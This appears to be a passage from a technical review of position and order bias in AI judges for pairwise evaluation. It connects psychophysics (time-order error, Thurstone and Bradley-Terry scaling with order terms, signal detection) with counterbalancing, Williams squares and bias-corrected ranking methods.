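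Suppose a listener compares tones with a 500-millisecond standard and has a difference limen of 30 milliseconds in either order. The point of subjective equality is 530 milliseconds in one order and 470 in the other. Pooling the orders averages two equally steep curves that lie 60 milliseconds apart, so the pooled curve rises more slowly than either. It reaches 75% at 538 milliseconds, which gives a difference limen of 38. This increase of more than a quarter makes the listener seem less sensitive, although only the bias differs between the orders. For the AI judge in the worked example, pooling raises the gap needed for 75% correct from 1.10 to 1.66.

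This distortion doesn't arise within a single order. Hellström and colleagues explain that a time-order error moves both the upper limen, where people call the comparison larger 75% of the time, and the lower limen, where they call it smaller 75% of the time. In the order centered on 530 milliseconds, the limens are 560 and 500 milliseconds, and half the distance between them is still 30.

Ulrich and Vorberg solve this by fitting a separate curve for each order and averaging the two difference limens. Each curve has its own slope, so the method also allows for a Type B effect. They fit the curves together, requiring the two curves' average to pass through 50% when the stimuli are equal.

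That condition holds only if the stimuli are alike in every other respect. A vertical line, for example, looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. Armstrong and Marks ran equal numbers of trials in each order, and when the lines were equal in length, people still judged the vertical one longer on 88% to 96% of trials. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* therefore replaces the fixed 50% point with one estimated from the data.

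AI judges can have the same kind of bias. If a judge prefers longer answers, it will tend to choose the longer of two equally good responses in both orders. Counterbalancing doesn't remove this preference, so a verdict that is the same in both orders can still be wrong.

### When the assumptions fail

The 60% ties and doubled log-odds depend on the calls being independent. At a temperature of 0, a judge that answers immediately nearly always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. The pair in the example would then always reverse, as would every other pair with a gap below 1.5, and every pair with a larger gap would have a consistent winner. Dropping the reversals would leave only the easy pairs, and the judge would seem certain about all of them.

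The result also depends on the slot advantage when an evaluator pools pairs with different gaps. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 0 and the other half a gap of 2, so the average is still 1. After dropping disagreements, the log-odds over all remaining pairs are 1.55 instead of 2. With no slot advantage, they would be 1.36. The order effect changes the result by affecting which pairs remain, since a stronger slot advantage removes close pairs more often than lopsided ones. The usual check for reversals can't detect this because no reversals are left.

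Averaging the log-odds requires the slot advantage to be the same for both responses, as the first section showed, though it doesn't require independence. If the advantages differ, more data from the same two prompts can't correct the result. The two orders provide two numbers, which are enough to estimate one quality gap and one slot advantage, but estimating separate advantages for A and B would require a third number. Any difference between the advantages therefore becomes part of the estimated quality gap.

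A constant shift is also the wrong model if the judge gives the two slots unequal weights. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (2024), the earlier meta-analysis by Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, found a Type B effect, so people may weight the two unequally. Unequal weights do less harm, because the log-odds averaged over both orders remain proportional to the quality gap.

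Random lapses cause more trouble. If the judge ignores the responses and picks at random on 10% of calls, its probabilities in the example become 0.882 and 0.390, and the average log-odds fall from 1 to 0.78. The drop is largest when one order produces a probability close to 0 or 1.

Extreme probabilities are also common in judges that write out their reasoning first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability over the possible answers when it compared two responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. After writing its reasoning, the model had nearly settled on a verdict, so its answer probabilities are a poor guide to whether a second attempt would reach the same one. An average of log-odds would then depend on tiny differences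 in probability, since 0.9999 corresponds to log-odds of 9.2 and 0.99999 to 11.5. For such a judge, it is safer to average the probabilities, or an evaluator can estimate the log-odds by repeating the whole comparison many times.

### How many reversals noise can explain

A high reversal rate can itself show that order matters, even without repeated calls. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use the formula behind the earlier example of random reversals. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p in either order, it reverses with probability

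2p(1 − p)

This never exceeds 50%, even with a mix of easy and hard pairs, so noise alone can't explain a higher rate.

Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from four open-weight models, each of which compared pairs of responses to 194 prompts in both orders. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. The overall rate was 55.4%. These are older models, so their rates are weak evidence about the best current judges, but the ceiling applies to any judge that has to name a winner.

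For comparison, Awuni and colleagues consider a judge that ignores the responses and picks the first slot with probability q. It reverses whenever it picks the same slot twice, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². This judge would match Gemma's reversal rate if q were about 0.88, and Yi's if q were about 0.63. These values don't estimate how often Gemma and Yi ignored the responses, because a judge can reverse on more than 50% of pairs and still respond to quality. The judge in the worked example reverses on 60% of pairs like A and B, yet picks the better response about 65% of the time.

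A reversal rate below 50% could reflect either noise or bias. A purely noisy judge with p = 0.7 would reverse on 42% of pairs, the same rate as Qwen. The judge in the worked example would also reverse on 42% if its slot advantage were 0.5 instead of 1.5. Awuni and colleagues therefore conclude that reversal rates alone can't show whether Llama and Qwen were noisy or mildly biased.

Position bias probably explains most of the reversals by Llama and Qwen too. In the same experiment, the panel as a whole chose the first slot in 77.8% of verdicts. On the 44.6% of pairs with the same winner in both orders, exactly half the verdicts went to the first slot, which accounts for 22.3 of those percentage points. The other 55.5 points must come from the 55.4% of pairs that reversed, so the judges must have chosen the first slot in both orders on nearly all of them. Pure noise would produce as many reversals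 toward the second slot as toward the first. Ties made up only about 3% of verdicts, too few to change these figures much.

Awuni and colleagues mainly wanted to measure whether judges favor responses from their own model family. They gave a response 1 for a win, and gave both responses 0.5 if the verdict reversed when the order was swapped. Responses scored 0.067 higher with a judge from their own family than with the other judges. The difference rose to 0.211 when they kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts.

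A reversed pair contributes nothing to the measured preference, even if the judge slightly favored its own family but the slot advantage was larger. The underlying preference is therefore probably higher than 0.067. But removing 55.4% of the pairs would raise 0.067 to only about 0.15 if the judges remained equally represented. The rest of the increase to 0.211 comes from a change in the sample, since Qwen supplies many more consistent pairs than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat 0.211 as a sensitivity check and not as a corrected estimate.

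The tie rule can also make position bias look like extreme favoritism toward one model family. When Awuni and colleagues used Gemma as the only judge, its results differed from those of the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, against 22.1% for Qwen. Gemma's position bias had left it with few consistent verdicts.

### Averaging before or after the verdict

An evaluator with access to the judge's probabilities can recover the signal in pairs whose verdict reverses with the order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared two procedures. One takes the judge's most probable verdict in each order and then combines the two verdicts. The other averages the probabilities from the two orders and then takes the most probable verdict. In the worked example, A wins from the first slot and loses from the second, so the first procedure gives a tie. The second gives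 a win for A, whose average probability is 0.651.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where a tie earns half a point.

| Judge and prompt | Verdicts first | Probabilities first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ties allowed, written reasoning | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no ties, written reasoning | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no ties, no written reasoning | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, no ties, written reasoning | 88.4% | 88.6% |
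| GPT-4o, no ties, no written reasoning | 89.7% | 90.5% |

When the two verdicts agree, both procedures give the same answer, so the improvement must come from pairs where the verdicts conflict. For Llama, the stronger of the two conflicting preferences was often the right one. GPT-4o gained less than a percentage point, so the benefit may be small for accurate judges. The largest gain also came from a prompt that allowed ties, and Llama did slightly better overall when ties weren't allowed.

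Calibration worsened as accuracy rose. For Llama with ties allowed, the average squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265. A tie always has a squared error of 0.25, while a wrong winner has an error of 1, so replacing ties with winners reduces the average error only if more than 75% of the new verdicts are right. Llama's new verdicts were right more than half the time but less than 75% of the time. Reporting the average preference as a number instead of a verdict gave an accuracy of 73.2% and a squared error between 0.207 and 0.222.

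### Agreement with people

Judging both orders and calling disagreements ties can't make a judge more accurate on a benchmark that gives half a point for a tie. The judge scores 1 on a pair if it is right in both orders, 0.5 if it is right in one and 0 if it is right in neither, which is the average of its scores in the two orders. The second call makes the result depend less on which order the evaluator chose. To raise accuracy, the evaluator has to use the strength of the judge's preferences, as in the comparison above.

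Evidence from a related task also suggests that balancing order helps only some judges. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one response at a time by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions. These judges have no second response to swap, but the list can start with score 1, score 5, or a score in the middle. Among six open-weight judges, some favored options near the top of the list and others those near the bottom.

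Xu and colleagues had each judge score every item ten times and averaged the results. In one condition, they balanced the list of possible scores so that each score appeared twice in every position. In a second, the order was random, and in a third, it stayed the same all ten times. The fixed order served as a control, because averaging ten attempts could improve the scores even if the order never changed.

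Two of the datasets had human ratings, which gave 12 combinations of judge and dataset. In 8 of the 12, scores from balanced orders correlated significantly better with human ratings than scores from the fixed order, by 0.02 to 0.08. The other 4 showed no clear difference. The judges with the strongest position bias improved most consistently. Balanced orders were barely better than random ones. The difference was detectable in only 2 combinations and never exceeded 0.015. About 70% of the total gain came from the first three balanced orders.

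Even where balancing the orders hardly changed the correlation with human judgments, it could change which response won. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt using the fixed order and then the balanced orders. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest position bias, it differed on 21% to 38%. A stable average correlation therefore doesn't rule out changes that matter to someone who keeps only the best response.

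A second kind of order effect remained after this correction. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Pairwise prompts that list several criteria may have a similar problem, which swapping the responses would not fix.

### Reporting order-sensitive pairs separately

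An evaluator can also leave the disagreements out of the ranking and publish them alongside it. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for Lit2Test, a benchmark of research proposals. Four models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared every pair of proposals from the same set in both orders. Of the 1,200 pairs, 950 had the same winner in both orders. The other 250 were order-sensitive, meaning the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie.

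Wang and colleagues argue that averaging the two verdicts would erase useful information, because an order-sensitive pair is one that the judge can't resolve. Their results support this interpretation. The table shows three of the six matchups, with 200 pairs in each. The last two columns give the first model's win rate, first with order-sensitive pairs counted as half a win and then with those pairs left out.

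| Matchup | Consistent wins | Order-sensitive | Counted as half | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 vs Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 to 38 | 72 | 63% | 70% |
| GLM-5 vs DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 to 46 | 61 | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 vs DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 to 4 | 16 | 94% | 98% |

Order-sensitive pairs are most common between models of similar strength, and leaving them out makes every winner look more dominant. Readers can use the published count to test how much this matters. Counting all 250 pairs as ties left the ranking of the four models unchanged. In the worst case, where every order-sensitive pair is counted as a win for the weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would beat GPT-5.2 by 110 to 90. Both would still rank ahead of the other two models.

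The separate count doesn't show why a pair was classed as order-sensitive. It includes pairs that the judge called a tie in both orders, although the judge's answer didn't change. Publishing separate counts for reversals, ties in one order and ties in both orders would distinguish position bias from a consistent judgment that two proposals are equally good.

Judging both orders also makes it easy to overstate the sample size. Lit2Test contains 2,400 judgments, two for each pair of proposals, so they are not 2,400 independent observations. If the two verdicts always agreed, treating them as independent would make the standard errors 29% too small. Wang and colleagues therefore counted each pair once. They also repeated the analysis by resampling whole sets of papers, since each set supplies six related pairs. The confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same.

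### Lists of three or more

Two responses have two possible orders, so judging both covers every case. A list of three has six orders and a list of four has 24, so evaluators usually run only some of them. The most common choice is rotation, which moves the first item to the end and repeats until every item has occupied every slot. Rotating three items produces the orders ABC, BCA and CAB.

Rotation cancels a preference for any slot, but it can miss effects that depend on which item comes before which. Suppose a judge's answer shifts in one direction when A comes before B, B before C, or C before A, and in the opposite direction when any of these pairs is reversed. Yuan and Yuan (2026) call this a precedence cycle in *Rotation Is Not Enough*. In each of the three rotations (ABC, BCA and CAB), two of the three conditions hold, so the answer shifts by the same amount every time. Averaging the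 rotations therefore keeps the whole effect, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. In the reversed orders (CBA, ACB and BAC), only one condition holds, so including them cancels the effect.

A Williams square, published in 1949, does this with no more calls than rotation when the number of items is even. For four items, one version is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each item appears in every slot once, and the third and fourth orders are the first and second reversed. Each item also comes directly after every other item exactly once, whereas in a rotation B comes directly after A in three of the four orders.

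When a judge rates several items in one prompt, nearby items can affect each rating. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three judges accepted or rejected 30 research proposals, one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point difference could arise without any order effect, because a rejected proposal can't appear again in the same list, which leaves slightly better proposals on average. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.9 to 8.9 points, all above 3.4, so the previous rating probably has a small effect.

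Yuan and Yuan compared the two designs on lists of four responses from RewardBench 2. They ran five open-weight judges on all 24 orders of each of 500 lists, then measured how much of the variation due to order remained after averaging over only four of those orders.

| Judge | Order variation left, rotation | Order variation left, Williams | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
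| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.3% | 4.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.2% | 7.7% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 10.8% | 5.6% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.7% | 5.0% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Williams squares left less variation for every judge, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is weaker. The differences in the table are about one percentage point or less. In a larger test on multiple-choice questions, the average gain of 0.7 points did not reach the significance threshold that Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. Averaging over all 24 orders gives the judge's answer without order effects, but that answer can still be wrong. Among lists where the order could change Llama-3.1-8B's answer, Williams squares reduced the rate of changed answers from 23.5% to 19.7%, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 points.

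A pair has only two possible orders, so rotation, reversal and a Williams square all amount to the same swap. A precedence cycle needs at least three items, so it can't arise between two responses. Once an evaluator has judged both orders, further calls can reduce random noise or test other features of the prompt, such as the labels.

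## Thurstone and Bradley-Terry scaling with an order term

Judging both orders corrects each pair separately. A scaling model can instead estimate the slot advantage once, from all the comparisons, and subtract it even from pairs that the judge saw in only one order. This can save many calls, but it works well only if the advantage is about the same for every pair.

### Thurstone's law and Case V

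Thurstone's law converts a win rate into a distance on a scale. In full, it reads

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two items' scale values, and x₁₂ is the win rate of item 1 expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve. A win rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. The square root is the spread of the difference between the judge's two momentary impressions. It depends on the spread of each impression, σ₁ and σ₂, and on the correlation r between the impressions. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both items, which makes r positive. If one excellent item makes the other look worse, r is negative.

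The law has more unknowns than equations if every pair has its own correlation, so Thurstone described five increasingly simple cases. Case I assumes one correlation for all pairs and a single judge. Case II extends this to a group of judges, Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV assumes that the spreads are nearly equal. Case V makes them exactly equal and uses that spread as the unit, which leaves

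S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 · x₁₂

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982), a review by one of the inventors of the Bradley-Terry model, describes Thurstone's Case V with equal correlations instead of zero correlations. This changes only the unit of the scale.

Suppose three chatbots have the win rates below, with x in parentheses. Each chatbot's scale value is 1.414 times the average of the x values in its row, counting 0 for the comparison with itself.

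| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average x | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0) | 64% (0.36) | 84% (0.99) | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| B | 36% (−0.36) | (0) | 69% (0.50) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C | 16% (−0.99) | 31% (−0.50) | (0) | −0.50 | −0.70 |

Averaging works because each row compares one chatbot with the same three chatbots. The three win rates don't fit a single scale perfectly, so the scale values only approximate them. The scale values predict that A beats B 66% of the time, A beats C 83% and B beats C 71%.

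Thurstone gave extreme win rates less weight than a plain average does, because he considered them less reliable. With 100 comparisons, one more loss moves x from 2.33 to 2.05 when the win rate is 99%, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when it is 55%. Bradley-Terry software usually finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable, which does this weighting automatically.

### Scaling without an order term

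Thurstone's law has no term for order, because σ₁ describes an item, whatever its position in the pair. Thurstone knew about order effects, but *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) sets aside "time and space errors" when people sort specimens freely, because chance decides which specimen they see first. With an AI judge, the evaluator chooses which item comes first in the prompt.

Suppose two systems are equally good, but system A always comes first and the first slot adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning. A wins 62% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model places it 0.5 above the other system. Case V also places A too high, by 0.44 in its own units. More comparisons only narrow the interval around the wrong value. For the Bradley-Terry gap, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 comparisons and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000.

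The error can be larger across a whole ranking. If an evaluator compares 20 equally good systems in alphabetical order, the alphabetically first system gets the first slot in all 19 of its comparisons, and the last system never does. Ordinary scaling then places the first system about 0.95 above the last, nearly twice the slot advantage, although adjacent systems differ by only about 0.05.

Real data can have this problem too. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fitted an order term to MT-Bench, an early benchmark of chatbot answers, and estimated it at −0.165, which favors the second slot. The model claude-v1 had appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b had appeared first far more often than second, so a ranking that ignored order would have overrated claude-v1. The paper prints a 95% interval of −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, but the upper limit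 is probably missing a minus sign, because −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval.

### Adding the order term

Statisticians began to add order effects to models of paired comparisons in the 1950s. Bradley credits Henry Scheffé with a 1952 analysis of variance that allowed for them. Harris's *A Revised Law of Comparative Judgment* (1957) extended Thurstone's law by giving a pair and its reversed version separate distributions of perceived differences. In the simplest case, the distributions have the same spread, but the slot advantage moves one up and the other down.

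Robert Beaver and D. V. Gokhale introduced an additive order effect into the Bradley-Terry model in 1975, and Roger Davidson and Beaver replaced it with a multiplicative one in 1977. Under the multiplicative version, being in the first slot multiplies an item's odds of winning by a constant. The log of that constant is the order term b, which is added to an item's log-odds when it comes first and subtracted when it comes second. A b of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65, and a b of 1.5 multiplies them by 4.5. Sports statisticians use the same model for home advantage, with the home team in the first slot.

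Fitting the ordinary model means finding scores that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. With the order term, the expected number of wins from the first slot must also equal the actual number. Suppose A and B are equally good, the first-slot advantage b is 0.5, and A comes first in 900 of 1,000 comparisons. A should win about 560 times from the first slot and 38 times from the second. The ordinary model is fitted only to A's total of 598 wins, so it puts A 0.40 ahead. The extended model must also match the total of 622 first-slot wins, 560 by A and 62 by B, and only equal scores with b = 0.5 match both totals.

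Fitting the order term takes almost no extra work. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a standard package that offers it with either the logistic or the normal curve. If the slot advantage is constant, the order term removes it from the scores and from any probability calculated from them. It doesn't change the original verdicts, so training labels taken from them still contain the order effect.

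### The same correction in signal detection theory

Psychologists use an equivalent correction for tasks with two choices. In *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, listeners chose the larger of two musical intervals. The correction starts from two rates. H is the share of "first" answers when the first interval was larger, and F is the share of "first" answers when the second was larger. If z converts a rate into standard deviations, as x did above, then

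sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Under a normal-curve model with an order term b, z(H) is the gap plus b and z(F) is minus the gap plus b. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels b and leaves twice the gap. Adding them cancels the gap and leaves 2b. The bias is minus half this sum, or −b, and a negative bias means the listener leans toward "first".

For example, a listener with H = 84% and F = 31% has z values of 0.99 and −0.50, a sensitivity of 1.49 and a bias of −0.25. The listener is right 84% of the time when the first interval is larger and 69% when the second is. Without the bias, both figures would be 77%. Authors use different units for sensitivity, so 76% correct in both orders gives 1.41 by this formula but 1 in the units of the first section.

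An evaluator can apply the formulas to an AI judge without knowing which response is better. If H is the rate of "first" answers with A in the first slot and F is the rate with B there, a negative sensitivity means that the judge prefers B. With log-odds in place of z, this calculation is the same as averaging the log-odds from the two orders. The scaling model also assumes that every pair has the same b, so it can correct pairs that the judge saw in only one order.

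### When the order term can be separated from quality

If A always comes first and usually wins, its wins could reflect quality, position or both. *DIAL* gives the exact condition under which the comparisons can separate quality from position. Part of that condition is that the comparisons are connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Otherwise, even the scores in a model without an order term would be undetermined, because no comparison would relate one group of items to the rest.

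The second requirement concerns loops, which are chains of comparisons that return to their starting item. Each comparison in a loop scores +1 if the item being left was shown first and −1 if it was shown second. The quality gaps cancel over a full loop, so the log-odds sum to b times the total score. The order term can be estimated if at least one loop has a nonzero total score.

| Comparisons | Loop and its total | Can b be estimated? |
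|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each come first against a baseline Z | No loop | No |
| A and B always come first, against C and D | A–C–B–D–A: 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | No |
| A before B, B before C, A before C | A–B–C–A: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | Yes |
| A, B and C first against Z, plus Z first against A | A–Z–A: 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |

The first design is a natural way to test new systems against an old one, but it can't separate quality from position. Raising the scores of A, B and C by 0.5 and lowering b by 0.5 would leave every predicted probability unchanged. The same is true of A and B in the second design.

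In the third design, the judge never sees a pair in both orders, but b can still be estimated. Adding the log-odds for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the log-odds for A over C, leaves b. This depends entirely on the difference model. If A does unusually well against C for a reason unrelated to order, the calculation still treats that as part of the order effect. The estimate is also imprecise. With win rates near 50%, its standard error is three times what it would be if the evaluator had split the same number of calls evenly between the two orders of each pair.

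The last design shows why one pair in both orders is enough when the comparisons are connected. Comparing A and Z in both orders gives a direct estimate of b, which the evaluator can then subtract from the results for B and C, but any error in b carries over to them. If the judge compares A and Z 100 times in each order and wins are about even, the 95% margin of error for b is about 0.28. An error of that size would move B and C up or down together by the same amount relative to Z. The distance between B and C would not change, because both receive the same correction.

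An order term is easier to estimate than terms for most other biases because the evaluator can change the order without changing the responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* contrasts order with a preference for elaborate answers. An elaborate answer is elaborate in every comparison, so raising its quality score predicts the same verdicts as raising the judge's preference for elaboration. In 48 sets of real judgments, changing the assumed size of this preference did not change how well the model fitted, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The paper's solution is similar to swapping the order. It presents the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so the style changes while the quality stays fixed.

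### DIAL's test with 21 judges

*DIAL* estimates a separate order term for each judge, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' scores toward human preferences. Its dataset contains about 410,000 judgments by 21 AI judges, 18 of them open-weight models. The judges compared responses from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, three collections with human preference labels, and saw every pair in both orders. The analysis left out ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the judgments. The estimated order terms differed in size and direction across judges, and judges with larger terms generally reversed their preference more often when the order was swapped.

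To test the correction, the researchers took the five judges most sensitive to order and unbalanced their data, keeping every judgment with the models in one standard order but only 5% of those with the order swapped. A simple statistical model that ignored both order and the identity of the judge became much worse at predicting new human choices. The versions with order terms remained stable on all three datasets.

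The simple model also lacked separate scores for each judge, so its decline doesn't measure the benefit of the order term alone. A better comparison is a version of *DIAL* without order terms. That version got worse when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of content, while the full version did not. But the artificial judges fit *DIAL*'s assumed model perfectly, with equal scores for all responses and an order term of 2.2, so this was an easy test for the full version.

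Simulations tested the accuracy of the order terms. With four judges, ten items and 20,000 comparisons, three quarters of them in the standard order, the typical error in b was 0.04, compared with 0.68 for a method that assumed no order effect.

### Why order-averaged probabilities don't fit

An evaluator who has judgments in both orders might average each pair's two probabilities and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the results. As the previous section showed, this average shrinks small log-odds gaps by a larger proportion than big ones. *DIAL* proves that the shrunken gaps therefore generally don't fit any set of scores once three items have all been compared with one another.

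Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and the order term b is 1.5. Averaging over the two orders shrinks each gap of 1 to 0.62, which puts A 1.25 above C. But comparing A and C directly, with a true gap of 2, gives 1.37. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

This can put items in the wrong order when some pairs are missing. Suppose the judge also compares C with a fourth item, D, which is better than C by 1.9. If the judge never compares A with C or D directly, the fitted scale puts A 1.25 above C and D 1.28 above C. D then ranks above A, although A is better by 0.1. This happens because D's lead over C is one large gap, while A's lead is made up of two smaller gaps, which shrink proportionally more.

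When the slot advantage b is small, so is the loss in log-odds. *DIAL* shows that it is about b²/2 for large gaps and less for small ones, so for b = 0.5 it is at most about 0.125. The evaluator can still avoid this error by keeping the verdicts from the two orders separate, recording which response came first in each, and estimating b as part of the model.

### Averages over random orders in batch ratings

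Averaging probabilities can also mislead when the judge rates items one after another in a single prompt. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, by Tianxi Li and Jie Ding, models a judge that accepts or rejects each item in a list. The log-odds of acceptance equal the item's quality plus a context term that depends on the previous ratings, whether the item comes first and how strict the judge is in that batch. Many evaluators shuffle the items, repeat the process and compare average acceptance rates.

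This works for finding the best item because random orders place every item in nearly the same mix of contexts, so a better item has a higher expected acceptance rate. Li and Ding prove that the chance of picking the best item approaches 100% as the number of batches grows, provided that item's lead exceeds a small margin, which shrinks as the list gets longer.

Comparing groups is harder because the acceptance rate is a curved function of quality. Suppose two items in group A have log-odds of −2 and 1, and two items in group B both have log-odds of −0.5. Both groups average −0.5, but group A's acceptance rates are 12% and 73%, an average of 43%, while both items in group B have a rate of 38%. Group A seems better only because its items vary more. Among items that the judge usually accepts, the same variation would make a group seem worse.

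Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads. A fair method should rank each group higher about half the time and show a significant difference in about 5% of cases.

| Result from comparing average acceptance rates | 30 batches | 150 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Names the more varied group as better | 83.1% | 98.1% |
| Finds a significant difference | 18.1% | 54.9% |

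More ratings make the mistake more certain because they reduce the noise but not the bias. Fitting the model first and then averaging the quality scores solves the problem. With one standard test, the false-positive rate was 3.8% to 5.5%. When one group really was better and the spreads were equal, both methods identified the better group at least 99.8% of the time.

The curvature would cause this error even if the judge ignored order, so better randomization can't prevent it. Whether it counts as an error depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which group will have more proposals accepted should compare acceptance rates, and group A does have more. The rates are misleading only as a measure of average quality on the log-odds scale.

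Pairwise evaluations have the same problem when they average win rates against a fixed baseline. A system whose responses vary widely in quality can have a different average win rate from a more consistent system with the same average score. Li and Ding note that Chatbot Arena avoids this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

### Slot effects that vary between pairs

If the slot advantage averages 0.5 but is 1.5 for a particular pair, subtracting the average leaves an error of 1.0 when the judge sees that pair in only one order. The error mostly cancels when the judge sees the pair equally often in both orders.

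*DIAL* simulated this problem by adding random variation to the slot advantage of each pair. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1, agreement between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.978 to 0.932, where 1 means identical rankings. The model still did better at every level than the version without order terms. But the test was lenient. Each judge saw a typical pair about 111 times, with roughly a quarter of those in the less common order, so part of the variation canceled. The variation was also unrelated to quality, so it didn't consistently favor good or bad items.

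If a judge weighted the two slots unequally, its order effect would vary with response quality. In the earlier example, the effect was 0.9 for poor responses and 0.1 for good ones. A single order term of 0.5 would correct the poor pairs by 0.4 too little and the good pairs by 0.4 too much. The scores would still be proportional to quality if every pair appeared in both orders, but not in an unbalanced design, and the fitted value of b would not reveal the problem.

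*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lets the order effect vary with how strong the items are. Sports statisticians sometimes give each team its own home advantage, and an evaluator could likewise give each system one score for the first slot and another for the second. The evaluator could estimate these scores from three systems compared in both orders, but not from a single pair. The verdicts don't determine whether a system's quality is its first-slot score, its second-slot score or their average, so the evaluator would still have to choose.

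### Dependent calls and items that always win

Scaling models also overstate the evidence if they count dependent verdicts as separate observations. If a judge at a temperature of 0 repeats the same answer 50 times, the standard errors are about seven times too small. Repetition can also distort the estimates by giving too much weight to pairs that the evaluator happened to repeat more often.

Statisticians can allow for some of this dependence. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes a method for experiments in which the same people judge every pair. *DIAL* treats all of a judge's verdicts on the same pair of models, in either order, as one cluster when it calculates uncertainty. In simulations with this kind of dependence, its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. In the real data, however, up to 42 judgments concern the same two responses,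 because 21 judges each saw them in both orders. Each cluster covers only one judge, so the intervals don't account for features of a response that affect several judges at once.

Another problem is that an item that wins every comparison gets an infinite estimated score. Any finite score predicts some chance of losing, so a higher score always fits better. The same can happen to groups. Bradley considers a taste test of four products in which two always beat the other two. One could still estimate the distance between the two winners, since one beat the other 46 times to 17, and likewise between the two losers. But the best-fitting distance between the groups would be infinite.

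The order term can also grow without limit if a judge always picks the same slot. A judge at a temperature of 0 can cause the same problem without such an extreme bias. If its verdicts on a fixed set of responses agree perfectly with some combination of scores and slot advantage, multiplying them all by ten fits the verdicts even better. The verdicts then give some information about the ranking but none about the size of the gaps between scores. Comparing systems over many different questions usually avoids this, because even a weaker system wins on some of them.

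The usual remedy is a penalty on large values, which keeps every estimate finite. Li and Ding recommend one for items that a judge accepts or rejects nearly every time. When the design is unbalanced, though, a penalty on the order term also shifts the quality estimates. If it reduces the estimate of b from 0.5 to 0.4, most of that 0.1 is added to the estimated quality of a system that nearly always came first.

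## Ties, instructions and probability calibration

A scaling model corrects verdicts after the judge has given them. An evaluator can also change how the judge answers, by allowing ties, adding instructions or adjusting its probabilities before picking a winner. Psychologists have long used an equivalent of the tie, the "undecided" response.

### What an undecided response adds

Fechner and most early psychophysicists let people say that they couldn't tell two stimuli apart, but the practice fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) argues for bringing it back. In its model, the observer is undecided when the second sensation minus the first falls between two boundaries.

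The table shows three invented observers comparing two equal stimuli. One unit is the spread of a single sensation.

| Observer | First / undecided / second | "First" in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries at −0.5 and 1, guesses evenly | 36% / 40% / 24% | 56% |
| Boundaries at −0.75 and 0.75, guesses "first" 65% of the time | 30% / 40% / 30% | 56% |
| One boundary at 0.22, never undecided | 56% / 0% / 44% | 56% |

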